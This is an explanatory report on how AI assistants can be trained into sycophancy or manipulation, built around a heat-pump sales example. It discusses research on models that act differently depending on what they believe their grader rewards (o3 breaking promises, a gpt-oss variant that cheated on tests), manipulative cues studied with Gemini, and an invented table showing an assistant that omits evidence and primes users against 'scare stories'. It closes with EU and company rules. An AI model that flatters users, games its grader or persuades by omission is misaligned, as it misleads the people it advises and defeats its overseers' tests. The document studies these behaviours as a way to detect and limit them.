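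An assistant trained for approval doesn't have to answer objections. On PERSUASIO, the debaters the crowd preferred were often not the ones who won under the rules. An assistant judged by onlookers learns to sound fluent and well informed, while one judged by the user may learn to stop arguing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how models tuned for approval drift towards the user's stated beliefs, a fault known as *sycophancy*. Agreeing often earns a higher score than disagreeing, because people and the reward models that predict their ratings sometimes rate a polished, agreeable answer above a correct one.

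Suppose the householder lives in a new house where a heat pump would work well, but says that heat pumps fail in the cold. A sycophantic assistant agrees that this is a sensible worry and recommends waiting. The householder gives it five stars and keeps paying for gas. A tester looking for pushy sales talk would find nothing wrong.

The harm can be much worse when someone badly needs to hear disagreement. *Position* (2026) cites reports of conversations in which people were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept agreeing with their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Such replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations.

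Researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy. *Institutional AI* attributes it to the training objective and concludes that better instructions won't fix it, whereas a study of how sycophancy emerges in training is titled *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). There may be several causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which training a model to be warm increased sycophancy, and other research in which the context of the interaction often increased it.

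### Models that work for their grader

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. Such a model looks like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

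The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. A test that obviously rewarded honesty would therefore have ranked the late version as more trustworthy.

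Learning to game one score may also make a model more responsive to graders in general. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These tasks involved code and promises rather than persuasion, and a company would normally give a model safety training before releasing it. So the results don't show that sales assistants behave like this, but they suggest a way to find out. A tester could train one copy of an assistant to believe that its grader counts sales, and another to believe that its grader asks buyers how they feel after a winter, then have both advise someone with an old, draughty house. If only the second mentions where the test took place, the company can't rely on the assistant to tell customers.

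### Changed beliefs and completed sales

Training on belief change has the advantage of rewarding a real effect on the listener, but the score rises by the same amount whether the new belief is true or false. A householder in a draughty cottage who moves from 40 to 70 adds as much to the score as one in a new house who does the same. In the British study, persuasion training also made models slightly less accurate, which a tester who measured only attitudes would have missed. A tester who asks only once also can't tell how quickly the change fades.

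An assistant trained to increase sales can often do so without changing anyone's beliefs. In the petition experiment, signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, so the assistant would probably learn to spot householders who are nearly convinced and get them to commit before they think again. The sales figures would also include people who signed an order to end the conversation and people who are about to move. A tester who waits for cancellations would find some of these cases, but would miss householders who regret the purchase and keep the pump.

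### Beliefs that survive the missing arguments

Another possible target is a belief that the person would still hold after hearing what the assistant left out. A tester can measure this by showing householders the whole test report after the conversation and asking again what they believe. Training on this measure encourages the assistant to mention the test house during the conversation, since the householder will read about it afterward anyway.

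Unfortunately, the assistant also has an incentive to teach the householder to ignore the report. It could warn that boiler companies spread "scare stories" about test conditions, and the householder's belief would then survive the report because they had learned to dismiss it. So the tester also needs a comparison group that reads the report without talking to any assistant.

The table gives invented results for three assistants that each talk to a large group of householders in old houses. The householders' average belief that the pump will cut their bills starts at 40 out of 100. People who only read the report end at 45.

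| Measure | Omits the test house | Mentions the test house | Omits it and warns of "scare stories" |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal wins | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| onlookers' average rating, 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| belief after the conversation | 70 | 48 | 70 |
| householders who order a pump | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| belief after also reading the report | 45 | 47 | 66 |

The assistant that mentions the house comes last on all four of the usual measures. When householders read the report, their belief falls by 25 points if the assistant said nothing about the house, by 1 point if it mentioned the house, and by 4 points if it warned of scare stories. The householders who heard the warning end up 21 points above people who read the same report on their own, although the 4-point fall alone makes the warning look nearly harmless. Those extra 21 points have no basis in the evidence, provided the assistant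 told the householders nothing else useful, such as how to get a grant. If it did, the comparison group would need to hear that too.

The comparison group also lets testers account for the finding that an objection can lower confidence even after someone answers it. Without that group, a tester might mistake this ordinary loss of confidence for a sign that the assistant had misled people.

This is the best of the five targets, but it needs a list of missing arguments, and a company could shorten that list by never giving its assistant the test report. The tester should therefore list what a competent seller would know, even if this assistant doesn't know it. E is harder, because only the householder knows about the move. Even with E, the prediction about bills still holds for whoever lives in the house, so the tester has to ask whether buying still makes sense as well as whether the pump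 would save money.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which influence can harm someone. *Process harm* occurs whenever a system deliberately tries to bypass a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the influence changes a person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that damages their interests.

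If the assistant falsely says that the price goes up tonight, it does process harm even if the householder ignores the claim or buys a pump that suits the house. An honest assistant can still recommend a pump that breaks down in its first winter, which is a bad outcome of a fair process.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

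The researchers counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the system was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed more minds about policy and persuaded more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. The version instructed to manipulate did better on some measures of belief about investments and supplements.

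A tester who counted cues would therefore conclude that one version was more than three times as manipulative as the other, even though the two differed little in their effect on opinions about policy. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that cues might predict outcomes, because developers can count cues before they release a model. But appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while vilifying other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

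Both measures have gaps that matter for the heat pump. The eight cues do not include leaving out an awkward fact, so an assistant that omits the test house could score zero. The outcome measure counts any movement towards the model's side, whether or not it harms the person, so talking someone out of a terrible investment would score as highly as talking them into one. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure *persuasive* efficacy partly for that reason, and experimental ethics prevented them from causing real harm.

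Safety results from one country may not carry over to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Whether a system may steer people

Dialogue rules could limit how an assistant argues even if winning is not its goal. A developer knows which documents the assistant has read, and so could enforce the "thoughtful" attitude from Parsons and colleagues' dialogues, under which the assistant may assert only what the grounded extension of its knowledge contains. An assistant that has read the test report would then be unable to claim A until it found a better answer to B.

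However, a language model does not store its knowledge as a graph of arguments, so somebody has to decide which arguments attack which, and ordinary readers often disagree about that. The rule also does not limit flattery or pressure. It would work best as a minimum requirement on what the assistant may claim.

Defenders of audience modelling can point to people who already want to change. A smoker who wants to quit may worry about gaining weight, and a doctor who knows this and talks about weight is doing a good job. A program that does the same seems unobjectionable. But this defence depends on the program and the person sharing a goal. The householder wants lower bills and the company wants a sale, and these goals coincide in only some houses. One check is whether anything the assistant learns about the householder could make it advise against buying. If it is told about the householder's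 move and merely switches to discussing resale value, it is using its model of the householder for the company's benefit.

In later work, van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser take a middle position. They hold that people in an argument want both to resolve the disagreement reasonably and to win, and that there is nothing wrong with this. Arguers may pick the points that suit them, adapt to their audience and choose their words for effect. This *strategic manoeuvring* becomes fallacious when the wish to be effective leads them to break a rule of reasonable discussion. An assistant could therefore talk about warmth to one householder and money to another, but it could not present the cold-weather test as if it settled the matter for an old house.

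This describes good human argument well, but it seems to assume the other side can manoeuvre too. A householder facing a system that can produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes can't check them all, let alone answer them.

The autonomy objection applies to all three positions, because each allows a system to start the conversation with a conclusion already chosen. In Akbulut and colleagues' account, rational persuasion respects autonomy if its goals are transparent and its evidence has to withstand the listener's scrutiny. A stricter critic could reply that the listener scrutinises only what the system selected. If the system has a hundred true arguments and presents only the five most likely to persuade this householder, the householder may reason without error from a very unrepresentative sample.

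The objection goes too far if it is meant to rule out all influence. An assistant that explained the whole test report would also change people's beliefs, and many householders want that help. The objection is much stronger when nobody asked to be persuaded, the seller chose the conclusion in advance, and the same system is talking to thousands of people, far more than a salesperson with a misleading pitch could visit.

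A system also risks erring in the opposite direction, by overriding people for their own good. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses both risks. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it criticises both optimising for immediate approval and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. It can raise these matters, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. This comes close to asking for beliefs that survive the missing arguments, with the important addition that the user gets to hear them.

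### Safeguards and their tests

Disclosing the assistant's aim is easy, but AI still shifted views in an election trial whose participants knew its aim. Distrust can also do harm, as when people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased resisted its corrections of their misconceptions. Knowing that the assistant works for the manufacturer is useful to the householder mainly as a reason to ask what it has left out. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, so their studies can't show whether disclosing the goal would have made the model less effective.

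Hearing the other side has better experimental support, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did. But that is evidence for adding a second speaker. If a seller's assistant chose its own counterarguments, the seller would have an incentive to make it choose weak ones. Stating the strongest counterargument would probably reduce sales, even if the assistant could answer it. A company is therefore unlikely to adopt this safeguard unless a regulator or a customer demands it. Somebody other than the company should choose the counterargument.

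An assistant could also ask, "Is there anything we haven't discussed that would stop you from buying?" This might bring out E. Unlisted objections were common enough in the tuition-fee experiment to be worth asking about, but the experiment did not test whether asking leads to better decisions. Salespeople ask the same question to find out what to argue against next, so it is a safeguard only if the householder can decline to answer and the assistant can reply, "Then you probably shouldn't buy one."

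A company could run every reply through an automated fact-checker, like the one in the British study, before sending it. This would catch an invented test, but not a reply that accurately cites the real test and omits the house. An audit like DECOR, which compares replies with the facts the model had, is better suited to catching omissions.

Measuring belief again later shows whether an effect lasts. In the political trials, most of the effect faded. But a householder who has signed a contract is still committed after the effect fades, and a false belief that nobody corrects may last for years. For heat pumps, the most useful follow-up would be to ask buyers after their first winter whether they would make the same choice again.

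Testers could measure, with little extra work, how much of a change in belief depended on leaving out the other side's arguments. Akbulut and colleagues' participants gave their final beliefs, then watched and read a debriefing and took a quiz on it. In the policy studies, testers could use the debriefing to present the other side's best arguments, then ask participants about their beliefs once more.

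### What the law and the laboratories cover

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy quotes, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, if these are meant to distort people's behaviour materially or in fact do so. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A neighbouring ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

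According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A later amendment added bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the added bans, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act's definition as based mainly on outcomes, but the wording seems to require both kinds of harm, a bad technique and a damaging result. Suppose the assistant deliberately conceals the test house, and the householder buys a pump that can't heat their home. A regulator would have to decide whether the omission was a deceptive technique and whether losing several thousand pounds is significant harm. If the householder forms a false belief but never acts on it, the ban doesn't apply.

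Other European rules place more weight on the process. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points to the Digital Services Act, which prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, and to the duty of fairness in data protection law. It is still unclear how these rules fit with the AI Act. The AI Act's transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to PPC Land, include telling people that they are dealing with an AI, though this doesn't tell them what the AI is trying to get them to do.

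The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model meets the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with additional harm at severe scale as a likely result. The same version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

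In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion before releasing its models, after recent models had reached its "medium" risk level (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports a further rewrite of the company's risk framework in August 2026, but a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks prompted it.

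Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing before release. This makes sense for coordinated campaigns, because investigators can look for patterns across many accounts. Monitoring works less well for a misleading sales assistant, because it can reveal what was said but not what the householder believed afterwards. A householder who never learns about the test house also has no reason to complain.

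The framework also focuses on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An assistant that cost a million households $1,000 each would reach that sum, but the separate sales may not count as a single incident. Akbulut and colleagues included milder harms in their studies partly because small individual losses can add up.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which deals with ordinary conversations, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that such red lines did not change in the 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the new version's five values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

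*SpecEval* (2025) introduced an automated audit of whether models live up to such documents. It picks out individual commitments, writes prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the answers. The audit could expose an assistant that breaks an explicit rule, but it would need the full test report to detect that the assistant had left out a fact. De Wynter and Yuan's results are also a reason not to rely on a language model's verdict about an argument.

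| Rule or policy | Outcomes it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | behaviour | requires a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm |
| Google's manipulation threshold | belief and behaviour | exploratory, and only for harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI's governance framework | behaviour and public opinion | relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | none directly, since it governs how the model treats people | depends on whether the model follows it |

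None of the four rules covers formal wins or judged persuasiveness. Leaving them out makes sense for preventing direct harm, because winning a game or impressing an onlooker hurts nobody. But developers can train an assistant to score well on either measure, and none of the rules restricts which scores they may use.
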